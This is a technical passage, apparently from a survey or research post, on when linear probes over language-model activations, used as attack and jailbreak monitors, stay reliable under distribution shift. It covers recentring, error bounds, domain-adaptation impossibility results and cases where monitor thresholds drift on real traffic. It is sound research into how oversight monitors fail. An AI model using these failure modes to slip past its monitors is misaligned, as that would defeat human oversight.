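This difference can be easy to miss in the theoretical literature. Lei and colleagues use uncentred matrices and mention in a footnote that a constant feature handles the offset, so their results cover a shift in the mean. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, assume Gaussian features with mean zero in both training and test data, so M and C are equal and the theory doesn't cover a shift in the mean. If its formulas are applied to centred activations, the results describe a recentred probe.

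### How large the mean is in language models

The average activation in a language model tends to be far from zero. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, by dividing the length of the mean vector by the root-mean-square length of the activations. The square of this ratio is the mean's share of the total second moment, the sum of the diagonal entries of M. The ratio generally rose during training, most clearly in the early and middle layers. In one late layer, the cosine between the mean and the leading eigenvector of M was close to 0.99, so the direction that dominates M is mostly the mean, and it largely disappears from C.

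Among the largest 0.1% of activation entries in deep layers late in training, the mean also accounted for a median of about 95% of an entry's squared value.

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) centre activations before computing any of their reported metrics. They cite earlier findings that activations share a common direction, and that a few dimensions dominate similarity measures while contributing little to a model's behaviour.

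The token vectors at the ends of the network are already shifted away from zero. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that earlier studies found these vectors spread almost evenly around a nonzero centre and traced the shift to Adam, the standard training algorithm.

A large mean does a probe no harm if it stays the same across datasets, but a small relative change in a long vector is a large absolute change. If a mean of length 100 turns by three degrees between two datasets, it moves by about 5 units, and a probe with a slightly wrong weight in the direction of that movement makes a noticeable constant error on the second dataset. None of these studies compares the means of a probe's training data and its deployment data, so they show that δ could be large but not that it usually is.

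Training can produce this kind of wrong weight. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes probes whose targets have a large average, such as a log-probability averaging −6.93. Gradient descent cannot fit that average through the offset alone in a limited number of steps, so the weights also grow along the mean activation, where every example has a large component. Such a probe can fit the source data well, but its scores will shift with the mean activation on any other dataset. The paper avoids this by centring both the activations and the targets.

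The effect of centring also depends on the statistic. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measured similarity between languages with and without subtracting each layer's mean. Centring changed the word-level measure by at most 0.010 and the sentence-level measure by up to 0.127.

### Recentring without labels

Target activations need no labels to reveal their mean, so one can subtract it and remove the constant error. A least-squares probe with an offset can be written as

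w·(x − μ_S) + ȳ_S,

where ȳ_S is the average source label, because the fit always passes through the averages. Recentring replaces μ_S with μ_T and keeps everything else. The best target probe has the same form, with weights w*_T and average label ȳ_T. Subtracting one from the other and averaging the square gives

excess after recentring = uᵀC_T u + (ȳ_T − ȳ_S)², with u = w − w*_T.

In the example, the feature that moved is unrelated to the label, so the average label is the same in both distributions and the excess falls from 1.01 to 0.01.

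Recentring can also increase the error. Suppose that a single probe, with weights w*, is best on both distributions. The average label then changes by w*·δ, and the squared constant error is (u·δ)² without recentring and (w*·δ)² with it. So recentring helps if the mean has moved mainly in directions that the best probe ignores, and does harm if the mean has moved because the labels have changed.

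This happens most often when class proportions change. In the earlier example, a single feature averages +1 on attacks and −1 on harmless prompts, with variance 1 in each class. With Gaussian classes and a threshold of 0, about 16% of harmless prompts raise an alarm and about 16% of attacks are missed, whatever the proportions. If the training data are balanced but only 1% of real traffic consists of attacks, the mean falls from 0 to −0.98. Recentring removes this shift, which in effect lowers the threshold to −0.98. The false-alarm rate rises to 49%, although the old threshold needed no correction. For squared error with labels coded 0 and 1, the same change adds 0.49² = 0.24 to the excess, about 24 times the variance of the labels in that traffic.

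Barrios and Barrios observed both outcomes. They set the threshold at the mean score of a batch, which is equivalent to recentring the scores. On a benchmark with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe scenes, this recovered 77% and 99% of the accuracy that the two best-ranking models lost to a badly placed threshold. When only 10% of scenes were unsafe, the typical recovery on two benchmarks was about half what it was with equal numbers, and on a third the new threshold did worse than the original. When every scene in a batch was unsafe, the average of the two models' scores flagged only about half of them, as expected with a threshold in the middle of the batch.

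A safer method is to recalibrate on target examples from a single class, since the class proportions then don't matter. For monitors this usually means harmless traffic, which is plentiful, though someone still has to check that it is harmless. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this with linear probes that detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, the same thresholds gave false-alarm rates of 12–20% on one dataset and 15–26% on another, depending on the model. Real users' prompts scored higher than Dolly prompts, some of which had also served as harmless examples in the probe's training. The researchers estimated that chance, from setting the threshold on only 200 prompts, would explain rates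 up to about 9%. Thresholds set on real users' prompts brought the rate back to 3–5% on new prompts from the same dataset.

The detection rate can instead fall. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that a threshold chosen to flag 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set flagged only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another, even though the probes separated toxic prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.944.

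If a probe ranks examples less accurately after transfer, changing its threshold cannot fix the ranking. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) therefore reports transferred AUROC separately from the error rates at the transferred threshold. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), both got worse. Its probes wrongly blocked at most 1.2% of harmless requests in one test set but 69–99% in another, which pairs harmless requests with similar harmful ones. Much of that increase came from the threshold, but AUROC on the paired requests was also only 0.70–0.86, compared with more than 0.99 on the original task.

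### From squared error to wrong decisions

A limit on squared error also limits the number of decisions that change. Let s and s′ be the scores of two probes on the same example, measured from the threshold, so that the sign of the score is the decision. Choose any positive number γ. If the signs differ, then either s is within γ of zero, or s is further out and s′ is on the other side of zero, which puts the two scores more than γ apart. By Markov's inequality, the share of examples with scores that far apart is at most the average of (s − s′)² divided by γ². Therefore

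P(signs differ) ≤ P(|s| ≤ γ) + E[(s − s′)²]/γ².

This is the margin bound, with all averages taken over the target distribution. It holds for every γ, so one can choose the value that makes the bound smallest. The squared difference includes any constant gap between the scores, so it depends on the uncentred matrix, with the constant feature included. If s′ comes from an unknown best probe, the ratio bound can limit the squared difference using source data, and adding that probe's error rate to the margin bound limits the error rate of the deployed probe.

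*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proves a corollary with the same structure for transferring a probe between two models. It compares the probe's scores in one model with the transferred probe's scores in the other, on the same inputs. Instead of the average squared difference, it uses the square of the paper's bound on the error in the transferred scores. The version here keeps the model fixed and changes the data.

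The bound is loose even in simple cases. In the two-feature example from the earlier sections, the best probe (1, 0) and the trained probe (1, 0.5) have an average squared difference of 0.25 on the target. If the features are independent and Gaussian, the best probe's score has variance 1, and the best γ is close to 1. About 68% of examples are within that distance of the threshold, and the second term is 0.25, so the bound on disagreement is 0.93. Measuring the margin with the trained probe's scores instead, which needs no labels, gives a bound of 0.88.

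The true disagreement is about 15%. For Gaussian features with mean zero, it follows from the angle between the two probes. Whiten the target data so that they spread equally in all directions. Each probe's decision boundary is then a plane through the origin, and the two decisions differ only in the two wedges between the planes. If the angle between the whitened weight vectors is θ, the wedges take up 2θ out of a full turn of 2π, and

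P(signs differ) = θ/π, where cos θ = wᵀM_T w′ / √(wᵀM_T w · w′ᵀM_T w′).

In the example, the cosine is 1/√1.25 = 0.894, so the disagreement is arccos(0.894)/π = 0.148. On the source, the cosine is 0.995 and the disagreement is about 3%, while the best margin bound there is 35%.

Two steps in the proof cause most of this slack. One counts every example near the threshold as a disagreement, although both probes make the same decision on most of them. The other is Markov's inequality, which allows for much heavier tails than a Gaussian has. Using the exact Gaussian tail would lower the target bound only from 0.93 to 0.68, so the near-threshold examples cause more of the slack. The bound also shrinks more slowly than the true disagreement as the probes become more alike. For small differences, the true disagreement is proportional to the root-mean-square difference, while the bound is proportional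 to that difference to the power of two thirds.

The angle formula is exact only if the scores are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Cao and colleagues found that individual activations were much closer to Gaussian after they removed the mean, which gives the formula some support for recentred activations. But a probe that separates two classes well produces two clusters of scores, with few examples near the threshold. Suppose the best probe's scores cluster around +3 and −3 with standard deviation 1, and the squared difference between the probes is still 0.25, all from independent Gaussian noise. The true disagreement is then about 0.3%, while the angle formula gives 5% and the margin bound 18%. A wide gap between the classes makes the margin bound far more useful, though it is still too large.

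### Worst-case error from class means and covariances

One can also bound the error rate directly, without a second probe. Suppose the scores of the attacks have mean m above the threshold and variance v. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, limits the share of attacks that score below the threshold:

miss rate ≤ v / (v + m²).

The proof starts by adding any t ≥ 0 to the shortfall m − s. An attack that scores below the threshold has m − s + t ≥ m + t, and the average square of m − s + t is v + t². By Markov's inequality, the miss rate is therefore at most (v + t²)/(m + t)². This bound is smallest at t = v/m, where it equals v/(v + m²). The same argument applies to harmless prompts when their mean score is below the threshold. The numerator v is the variance of the scores within the class, which is a centred moment, and the denominator v + m² is their average square,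 which is an uncentred one.

The mean and variance alone can't give a tighter limit, but typical distributions have far lower error rates. In the example with class means of +1 and −1 and variance 1, the inequality allows an error rate of 50% in each class, compared with 16% for Gaussian scores. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1%, the mean harmless score has to be almost 10 standard deviations below the threshold, while 2.3 are enough if the scores are Gaussian.

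The minimax probability machine, which Lanckriet and colleagues introduced in 2002, turns this limit into a training method. As *A Unified Robust Classification Model* (2012) explains, it chooses the weights and offset that maximize worst-case accuracy over all distributions with the given class means and covariances. Guaranteeing an accuracy of α in both classes requires each class's mean score to be at least √(α/(1 − α)) standard deviations from the threshold, on the correct side. *Optimally Training a Cascade Classifier* (2010) compares this condition with the one for Gaussian classes, where the required distance is the Gaussian quantile of α and is much smaller for high accuracies. Monitoring often requires treating misses and false alarms differently, and *A Minimax Probability Machine for Non-Decomposable Performance Measures* (2021) describes versions that weight the two classes unequally.

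To give a guarantee on the target distribution, all of these methods need the mean and covariance of each class there, and estimating those requires target labels. Unlabelled target data provide only the mean and covariance of the two classes combined. Class statistics from the source can be used instead only if the shift has not changed them. For a probe that is already trained, a guarantee requires only the mean and variance of its scores in each class. But anyone with enough labelled target examples to estimate those four numbers can also count the probe's mistakes on the same examples, which will usually give a more accurate estimate of its error rate.

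## What feature statistics cannot show about the labels

The ratio bound and the difference bound both assume that the same probe is best on source and target. If the best probe changes, a transferred probe makes an additional error that no amount of unlabelled data can measure. A developer can assume this error is zero, reduce it by reweighting the source examples if the labelling rule has stayed the same, or measure it with target labels.

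### Three parts of target error

When the best probes differ, the ratio bound gains a second term. For a probe w trained on the source,

√(target excess) ≤ √(ρ × source excess) + G.

The first term comes from the training mistake, w − w*_S. The second is the gap between best probes, measured on target data:

G² = (w*_S − w*_T)ᵀM_T(w*_S − w*_T).

The target error therefore has three parts: the error of the best target probe, the source excess scaled by ρ, and the gap. The triangle inequality also gives a lower limit:

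√(target excess) ≥ G − √(ρ × source excess).

As the source data grow without limit, the source excess goes to zero and the target excess approaches G². *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2025) obtains the same limit for ridge regression.

The training mistake and the gap can add up or cancel. In the two-feature example, the trained probe is (1, 0.5), the best source probe is (1, 0), and √(ρ × source excess) is 0.5. Suppose the second feature, the trace of prompt length, relates to the label on the target, with a best weight of −0.5. Then G is 0.5 and the target excess is 1, the most the bound allows. If the best weight is +0.5 instead, G is still 0.5, but the trained probe is the best target probe, so its excess is 0. The target features can have the same distribution in both cases.

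Target labels enter through the vector h = E_T[yx], the average product of the label with each feature. The best target probe is M_T⁻¹h, and its error is E_T[y²] − hᵀM_T⁻¹h. With labels coded +1 and −1, the average of y² is 1, so h is the only unknown. Unlabelled target data determine M_T, and source labels determine w*_S and the source excess, but neither determines h. Without h, one cannot compute the best target probe's error or the gap. The features still give a crude limit on the gap. The best target probe's scores cannot have a larger mean square than the labels, so G is at most 1 plus the root-mean-square target score of w*_S.

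### Identical features with reversed labels

Suppose a single feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability on both source and target. The label equals the feature on the source and its opposite on the target. Both second moments are 1, so ρ = 1 and the discrepancy is 0. The best source probe, w = 1, makes no errors on the source. On the target, its score is always off by 2, so its squared error is 4, and every decision is wrong. The probe w = −1 is perfect on the target, so the whole error comes from the gap, which is 2 and equals the crude limit.

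*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how adaptation can make the feature distributions identical but the labels opposite. The source is spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 0, with label 1 above −½, and the target is spread evenly from 1 to 2, with label 1 below 1½. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ is correct on both. Shifting both intervals onto the one from 0 to 1 makes the feature distributions identical, but the source label is then 1 in the upper half and the target label is 1 in the lower half. Every classifier is now wrong about each point on exactly one of the two distributions, so its two error rates add up to 1. Subtracting each distribution's own mean would align the intervals in the same way, which is a further risk of recentring.

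Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the case where class proportions differ. If the features have identical distributions, a classifier's source and target error rates must add up to at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions, a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1. For a balanced source and a target with 1% attacks, this gives about 0.14. A simpler argument gives a stronger bound of 0.49, because the classifier raises alarms at the same rate on both distributions and its error rate on each is at least the gap between that rate and the true share of attacks. Both bounds are zero in the reversed-label example, where the class proportions are equal.

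In experiments on three datasets of handwritten and street-number digits, the same researchers trained a network to make its source and target features indistinguishable. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept rising. The decline fits the theory because class proportions differed between the datasets, but the experiments did not isolate that difference as the cause.

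### A fixed rule that is not linear

The gap can also open when the labelling rule never changes. Let y = x² everywhere, with x uniform on [0, 1] on the source and on [1, 2] on the target. The best lines are

source: x − 1/6

target: 3x − 13/6.

Each line has a squared error of 1/180, or about 0.0056, on its own distribution. The two lines differ by 2 − 2x, and the mean square of this difference on the target is 4/3. The source line's error on the target is therefore 4/3 + 1/180 ≈ 1.34, about 240 times its error on the source.

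Including the constant feature for the offset, ρ is about 13.9. The source line has no excess error on the source, so the ratio bound would imply none on the target. Even multiplying the total source error by ρ gives only 0.077. The source data contain few signs of the problem. If the labels also had noise of variance 1, a standard test for curvature would need about 1,400 labelled source examples to detect it 80% of the time. Such a test also covers only the range of the source, so it could not rule out a rule that is exactly linear on [0, 1] but bends at 1.

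A gap in squared error doesn't always harm classification. In the earlier one-feature example, where the class means and the labels are both +1 and −1, the best slope is 0.5 when the classes are balanced and about 0.04 when 1% of prompts are attacks. Least squares shrinks the slope because predicting "harmless" is nearly always right. But both slopes are positive, so the two probes rank prompts in the same order and have the same AUROC.

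### Impossibility results

Statisticians have asked whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid these failures by using the unlabelled target data better. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three premises that people commonly use to justify transfer:

- Similar features: classifiers of the given class can hardly tell source and target apart (their discrepancy is small).
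- A good common classifier: some classifier in the class has a low error on both.
- Covariate shift: the labelling rule is the same on both.

If the source and target features are similar and a good common classifier exists, ordinary training on the source is enough, and Redko and colleagues point out that assuming covariate shift is then redundant. If only one of these two conditions holds, no algorithm without target labels is guaranteed to succeed, even under covariate shift.

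To see why the features must be similar, suppose the target lies where the source has no data. Take two labelling rules in the class that agree on the source and give opposite labels everywhere on the target. Whichever rule is true, covariate shift holds and one classifier in the class is perfect on both source and target. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it returns the same classifier. That classifier's target error rates under the two rules add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more. So for one of the rules, the learner's target error rate is at least ½ with probability at least ½, however many examples it has. For linear probes, the same problem arises whenever ρ is infinite.

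A different construction shows why a good common classifier is needed. The source lies on the odd multiples of a small number ξ in the interval from 0 to 1, all with label 0, and the target lies on the even multiples, all with label 1. Each classifier answers 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. A threshold at one end of the interval is perfect for the source, and a threshold at the other end is nearly or exactly perfect for the target, but the source and target error rates of any single threshold add up to at least about 1 − ξ. Covariate shift holds only because no point belongs to both distributions. As ξ shrinks, the second-moment matrices become equal and ρ approaches 1, but the best source probe is the constant 0 and the best target probe is the constant 1, so the gap between them is 1. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, complete the argument by adding a second labeling rule, which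 gives label 0 everywhere. No algorithm can distinguish the two rules without target labels.

Adaptation can require many examples even when the labelling rule is simple, unlike the artificial rule that alternates from one point to the next. Ben-David and Urner (2012) show this in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. In one of their settings, every target example has the same label, and the source gives every region at least half the probability that the target gives it. A single labelled target example would reveal the label. Without one, the learner has to wait until a labelled source input also appears in the unlabelled target sample, because the source may contain other inputs with the opposite label. The combined number of source and unlabelled target examples therefore has to grow with the square root of the number of possible inputs. For a trillion inputs, and a 10% limit on both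 the error rate and the chance of failure, that is about 775,000 examples.

For smooth rules on continuous features, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. With 100 features, a modest smoothness constant of 2 and the same 10% limits, Redko and colleagues' formula gives a requirement of more than 10²³ examples. This is the worst case over all rules of the given smoothness. Linear rules are far more restricted, and the number of examples they need grows only in proportion to the number of features.

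Unlabelled target data do help if the source covers the target. An example in the survey has three points in a row, with labels 1, 0 and 1. The source contains all three, while the target contains the middle point and one of the outer two. No linear classifier gets all three right, so one that is correct on the target must misclassify the outer point that the target lacks. A few unlabelled target examples are enough to identify that point, which the source labels cannot do. Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which most of the large sample can be unlabelled target data, and the labelled source sample need be no larger than in ordinary learning.

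### Estimating accuracy without labels

Estimating how well a fixed probe works on the target is not necessarily easier than training a good one. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that estimating the performance of arbitrary classifiers is possible only if the assumptions about the shift, together with the source data and target features, determine the target's labelling rule. Therefore, no estimation method can work for every kind of shift.

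Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks and 30% of harmless prompts in a balanced test set, so it flags 60% of the set. On the target data it flags 36%, and the developer can see only its output of "flag" or "pass" for each prompt. If only the class proportions have changed, 10% of target prompts are attacks and the monitor's accuracy is 72%. If the probability of an attack given the monitor's output has stayed the same, 35% are attacks and the accuracy is 83%. More unlabelled prompts would make the 36% estimate more precise without showing which explanation is right.

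The same problem affects thresholds that must control the error rate in each class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies methods that output a set of possible labels, which must include the true label with a given probability in every class. The thresholds depend on the score distribution within each target class, but unlabelled data give only the distribution of scores across all classes. The paper constructs pairs of targets with identical features but different class-wise scores. It notes that these examples do not rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or another assumption that links source and target.

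Even if some feature is assumed to remain reliable, feature statistics cannot show which one. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a two-dimensional example in which a learner should project the data onto one of two axes, and the correct choice depends only on how the target is labelled. For a truth probe, one axis might be truth and the other the probability of the text. A researcher could see from negated statements that the two features now disagree, but would need labels to know which one the probe should follow.

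### A truly linear rule

If the average label is the same linear function of the features on source and target, the gap is zero and ordinary least squares finds the right weights from source data alone. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, shows that the target excess then falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of source examples. The error of the best target probe is still unknown without an assumption about the label noise. If labels are noisier on long prompts than on short ones, even a perfect probe will have a higher total error on the long prompts.

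The average of 0/1 labels at a given activation vector is rarely linear in the features, because it is a probability and a linear function of unbounded features eventually leaves the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression more plausibly assumes that the log-odds of the label are linear. If they are, the true weights minimise the expected cross-entropy at every activation vector, and therefore on every distribution of activation vectors, so covariate shift does not change the best logistic probe.

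### Importance weighting

If the rule is not linear but stays the same, one can weight the source examples to imitate the target. Give each example the weight θ(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x), the ratio of the target density to the source density. Since θ(x)p_S(x) = p_T(x) and the labels follow the same rule,

E_S[θ(x)(w·x − y)²] = E_T[(w·x − y)²].

Minimising the weighted source error therefore leads to the best target probe as the data grow, and requires no target labels. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proved that these weights are asymptotically optimal when the model is misspecified, meaning no choice of parameters reproduces the true rule.

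Weighting does not help in the x² example, because the source has no examples between 1 and 2. Suppose instead that the source is uniform on [0, 2]. The unweighted best-fit line is 2x − 2/3, with an error of 0.089 on the target. The weights are 0 below 1 and 2 above it, so the weighted fit uses only the upper half of the source. Its error on the target approaches 0.0056, the lowest any line can achieve.

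Half of the source examples contribute nothing to that fit. In general, n weighted examples provide roughly as much information as n/E_S[θ²] unweighted ones. For two Gaussians with the same variance and means δ standard deviations apart, E_S[θ²] equals e^(δ²). At δ = 3 this is about 8,100, so 10,000 labelled examples provide little more information than one unweighted example. A shift of only 0.3 standard deviations in each of 100 independent directions gives the same result, because the squared shifts add up to 9.

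Importance weighting can be impractical even when ρ is finite. In the two-feature example, ρ is 25, but if the features are Gaussian, E_S[θ²] is infinite because the variance of the second feature more than doubles. The labelling rule in that example is linear, so the weights would add variance without correcting anything.

An unbounded density ratio does not always reduce the effective sample size so severely. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the example of a uniform source on [0, 1] and a target with density −log x. The ratio goes to infinity at 0, but its mean square is 2, so weighting reduces the effective sample size by only about half. In practice the ratio is unknown, so their method first estimates a bounded ratio, that of the target density to the density of a mixture of source and target.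 It then caps the estimate and converts it to the ordinary ratio. They prove near-optimal convergence rates for the resulting regression, provided that θ has a finite moment of order higher than 2, the ratio to the mixture is smooth enough, and the unlabelled samples grow fast enough relative to the labelled one.

Weighting can also make a good classifier useless. In a construction by Ben David and colleagues, here with specific numbers, the source is uniform on [0, 1], with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The target is uniform on [0.9, 1]. The classifiers again answer 1 below a threshold and 0 above it, and the best source threshold is 0.7, with an error rate of 10%. If the target labels are 1, as covariate shift implies, this threshold is wrong on every target example and weighting corrects it completely. If the target labels are 0, the original threshold is perfect and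 weighting makes it wrong every time. The source data and the target features are identical in the two cases. (The survey by Redko and colleagues prints label 1 for the second case too, but the errors it lists fit only label 0.)

### More source data under a changed rule

When the labelling rule changes, collecting more source data can make a probe worse on the target. Nguyen and colleagues calculate this effect for ridge regression on Gaussian features, with the penalty tuned for the source. In their simplest case, the features are uncorrelated, have variance 1 and do not shift. The best source weights have length 1, and the best target weights have length κ and lie at an angle θ to them. A probe with no training data has zero weights and an excess error of κ² on the target. With unlimited source data, the excess error is the squared distance between the two weight vectors, 1 − 2κ cos θ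 + κ². Training on that much data therefore helps only if κ cos θ is greater than ½. If the two vectors have the same length, the angle must be less than 60 degrees. If the labels are reversed, the excess error rises from 1 to 4 as the source data grow. The threshold does not depend on label noise.

If some features vary much more than others, adding source data can lower target error over one range and raise it over another. Ridge regression learns the weights of high-variance features first. When the labeling rule changes only for low-variance features, target error falls at first, then rises if the change is strong enough, because the probe learns weights that don't apply to the target. When the rule changes strongly for high-variance features, target error is highest at an intermediate amount of data. A drop in target error over the first few thousand source examples therefore doesn't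 guarantee that it will keep falling.

To test the theory, the researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to infer linear rules in 32 dimensions from examples in the input. The transformers' errors closely matched the theory's predictions, including the prediction that more examples increase the error when the final question follows a sufficiently different rule. Experiments on classifying images of digits and clothing showed similar patterns.

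### A few target labels

A labelled target sample measures all three parts of the error together. For a trained probe, 100 random labelled examples give its error rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, regardless of the number of features. In the reversed-label case, one labelled example is enough to choose between w = 1 and w = −1. Detecting missed attacks takes a larger random sample when attacks are rare. If 1% of prompts are attacks, 100 random prompts contain only one attack on average.

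Training a new probe needs many more labels. With d features, m target labels and noise variance σ², the expected excess of least squares is about σ²d/m when m is much larger than d. Call this V. It can pay to combine the new probe with the source probe. Suppose there is enough source data that the source probe equals w*_S. Giving weight α to the new probe and 1 − α to the source probe results in an expected excess of

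α²V + (1 − α)²G².

The best choice is α = G²/(V + G²), which gives an excess of VG²/(V + G²), lower than either probe's excess alone. With 100 features, 1,000 target labels and noise variance 1, V is about 0.1. If G is 0.5, the source probe's excess is 0.25 and the combined probe's is about 0.07. One can estimate G² from the same labels, because the average squared difference between the two probes' target scores has expectation G² + V.

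*A Class of Geometric Structures in Transfer Learning* (2022) proves that a refined form of this interpolation is minimax optimal for linear regression, meaning no other method has a better worst case. It bounds the Fisher–Rao distance between source and target, which for a fixed noise level is the gap G divided by the noise's standard deviation. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning* (2020) also measures the similarity of two tasks by a distance between their true parameters, and derives limits on how well any method can do with labelled data from both.

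Another option is to train one classifier on a weighted sum of the source and target errors. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) shows how to choose the weights from the sample sizes, the divergence between the feature distributions and the complexity of the classifier class. Pooling the data without choosing weights this way can produce a large error. With 100 target and 9,900 source examples, the source has 99% of the weight, and the classifier keeps nearly all of the error that the shift causes. Feng and Tian describe a safeguard that pools the data only if the estimated shift, including the joint error of the best common classifier, is small compared with the sampling error of training on the target alone. Otherwise it ignores the source. Up to constant factors, the resulting error bound is never worse than the one for target data alone.

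A few target labels are more useful when the best probe can have changed in only a few ways. If the change is confined to k known directions, one needs to estimate only k numbers, and V falls from σ²d/m to about σ²k/m. With three directions, 50 labels and noise variance 1, V is about 0.06. But *When few labeled target data suffice* (Ha and Chen, 2025) notes that if the change can be arbitrary, a few target labels are generally not enough, even with unlimited source data and unlimited unlabelled target data.

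Their theory assumes that the label causes the features through linear equations and that a shift alters parts of those equations. They develop three methods for three kinds of shift. Each method starts from a probe trained without target labels and adjusts it using the few target labels available. One starting point is the probe that performs best on the source data among those whose scores have the same distribution on source and target. If the kind of shift is unknown, their algorithm adjusts probes from several starting points and keeps the one that performs best on a small held-out set of target labels. They prove that this algorithm is nearly optimal for a broad range of shifts, but test it only in simulations.

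## Estimating the bounds from limited data in high dimension

The bounds so far assume exact second-moment matrices and allow any error in the probe's weights. In practice, a developer trains the probe on a limited number of labelled source examples, and that number determines how large the error is likely to be. The developer also estimates M_S and M_T from a limited number of activation vectors. With too few vectors, the estimated ratio ρ is unreliable and can exceed 10 even when source and target are the same distribution.

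### The expected error of a least-squares probe

Suppose the labels follow y = w*·x + ε on both distributions, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². Let M̂_S be the average of xxᵀ over the n training examples, and suppose it has an inverse. Least squares multiplies M̂_S⁻¹ by the average of yx. Substituting for y shows that the mistake in the weights is

u = M̂_S⁻¹ × (average of εx).

The noise is independent from one example to the next, so the expected value of uuᵀ is (σ²/n)M̂_S⁻¹. The target excess uᵀM_T u equals the trace of M_T uuᵀ, the sum of its diagonal entries, and therefore

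expected target excess = (σ²/n) tr(M̂_S⁻¹M_T).

When the two matrices share eigenvectors, the trace equals the sum of ratios t_i/s_i from Lei and colleagues. In the two-feature example, this gives 26σ²/n, compared with 2σ²/n without a shift. The trace formula also applies to matrices without shared eigenvectors.

The matrix in the formula is computed from the training examples, so its sampling error does not bias the result. Tripuraneni and colleagues also average over the training examples. For Gaussian features with mean zero, they get an expected excess of σ²/(n − d − 1) times tr(M_S⁻¹M_T), where d is the number of features and M_S is the exact matrix. With 4,096 features and 8,192 examples, this is twice what using σ²/n would give. Even without a shift, it is about as large as the label noise.

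The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues of the whitened matrix A, and ρ is the largest one, so the same shift can affect them very differently. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang et al., 2023) works out the case of Gaussian features that are uncorrelated with variance 1 on the source and have a different mean on the target. If only the mean changes, by a distance of 5, the trace rises from d to d + 25 and ρ rises from 1 to 26. With 4,096 features, the increase in the trace adds 0.6% to the expected excess.

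### Logistic probes

Ge and colleagues prove that the trace also applies to probes trained by maximum likelihood, including logistic regression, with Fisher information matrices in place of the second-moment matrices. Fisher information measures how sharply the expected loss curves around the true weights. For least squares with noise variance 1, it is M. For logistic regression, it is the average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where p is the true probability of a positive label, so examples near the decision boundary count most.

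If the model is correct, the target excess is at most a constant times tr(I_S⁻¹I_T)/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, where I_S and I_T are the source and target Fisher matrices. No other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it uses unlabelled target data. The theorem doesn't require a bounded density ratio, but it does require a minimum number of examples. In the paper's logistic example, this minimum grows with the fourth power of the number of features, so 4,096 features would require more than 10¹⁴ examples. The minimum may be far from tight, according to the paper. For real probes, the trace is therefore a well-motivated estimate, not a guarantee.

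In that example, the target mean moves a distance r in a direction that the true probe ignores. This shift doesn't change any label probabilities, but the trace grows from about d to about d + r² because one cannot tell from training that the direction is irrelevant.

### Using the target matrix in training

Plain least squares does not use target activations. When the best weights are known to be small, Lei and colleagues improve on it by multiplying the least-squares weights by a fixed matrix, which a convex program can find from the source and target second-moment matrices. If these two matrices share eigenvectors, the resulting estimator's worst-case excess is at most 1.25 times the lowest that any estimator can achieve.

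In the two-feature example, with 100 training examples, noise variance 1 and best weights of length at most 1, the optimal matrix multiplies both weights by 0.79, which lowers the worst-case expected excess from 0.26 to 0.206. Ridge regression with the best penalty is simpler and almost as good here, at 0.210. But Lei and colleagues give another example in which ridge regression, even with the best penalty, is worse by a factor that grows with the fourth root of the number of features.

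Liu and colleagues extend the result to any pair of matrices, proving that an estimator of the same form comes within a constant factor of the best possible if both matrices are known. They also describe a case of ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent in which the source variances fall off as i^(−a), where i is the rank of the direction, and the target depends about equally on the first d₀ directions. Target error hardly falls until the number of source examples reaches roughly d₀^(a+1), or about 1,800 when d₀ = 20 and a = 1.5, and then it drops quickly. An early plateau in target error may therefore be temporary, as Nguyen and colleagues found an early fall may be.

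Most developers will use ridge regression and choose the penalty by cross-validation on source data. That is reasonable if nothing is known about the direction of the best weights. Lei and colleagues show that if those weights are drawn at random with the same variance r² in every direction, the best linear estimator on any target is ridge regression with penalty σ²/(nr²), which does not depend on the target. For particular weights, the best penalty can be different. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) prove in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* that it can even be negative under a shift, depending on how the weights line up with the source and target covariances.

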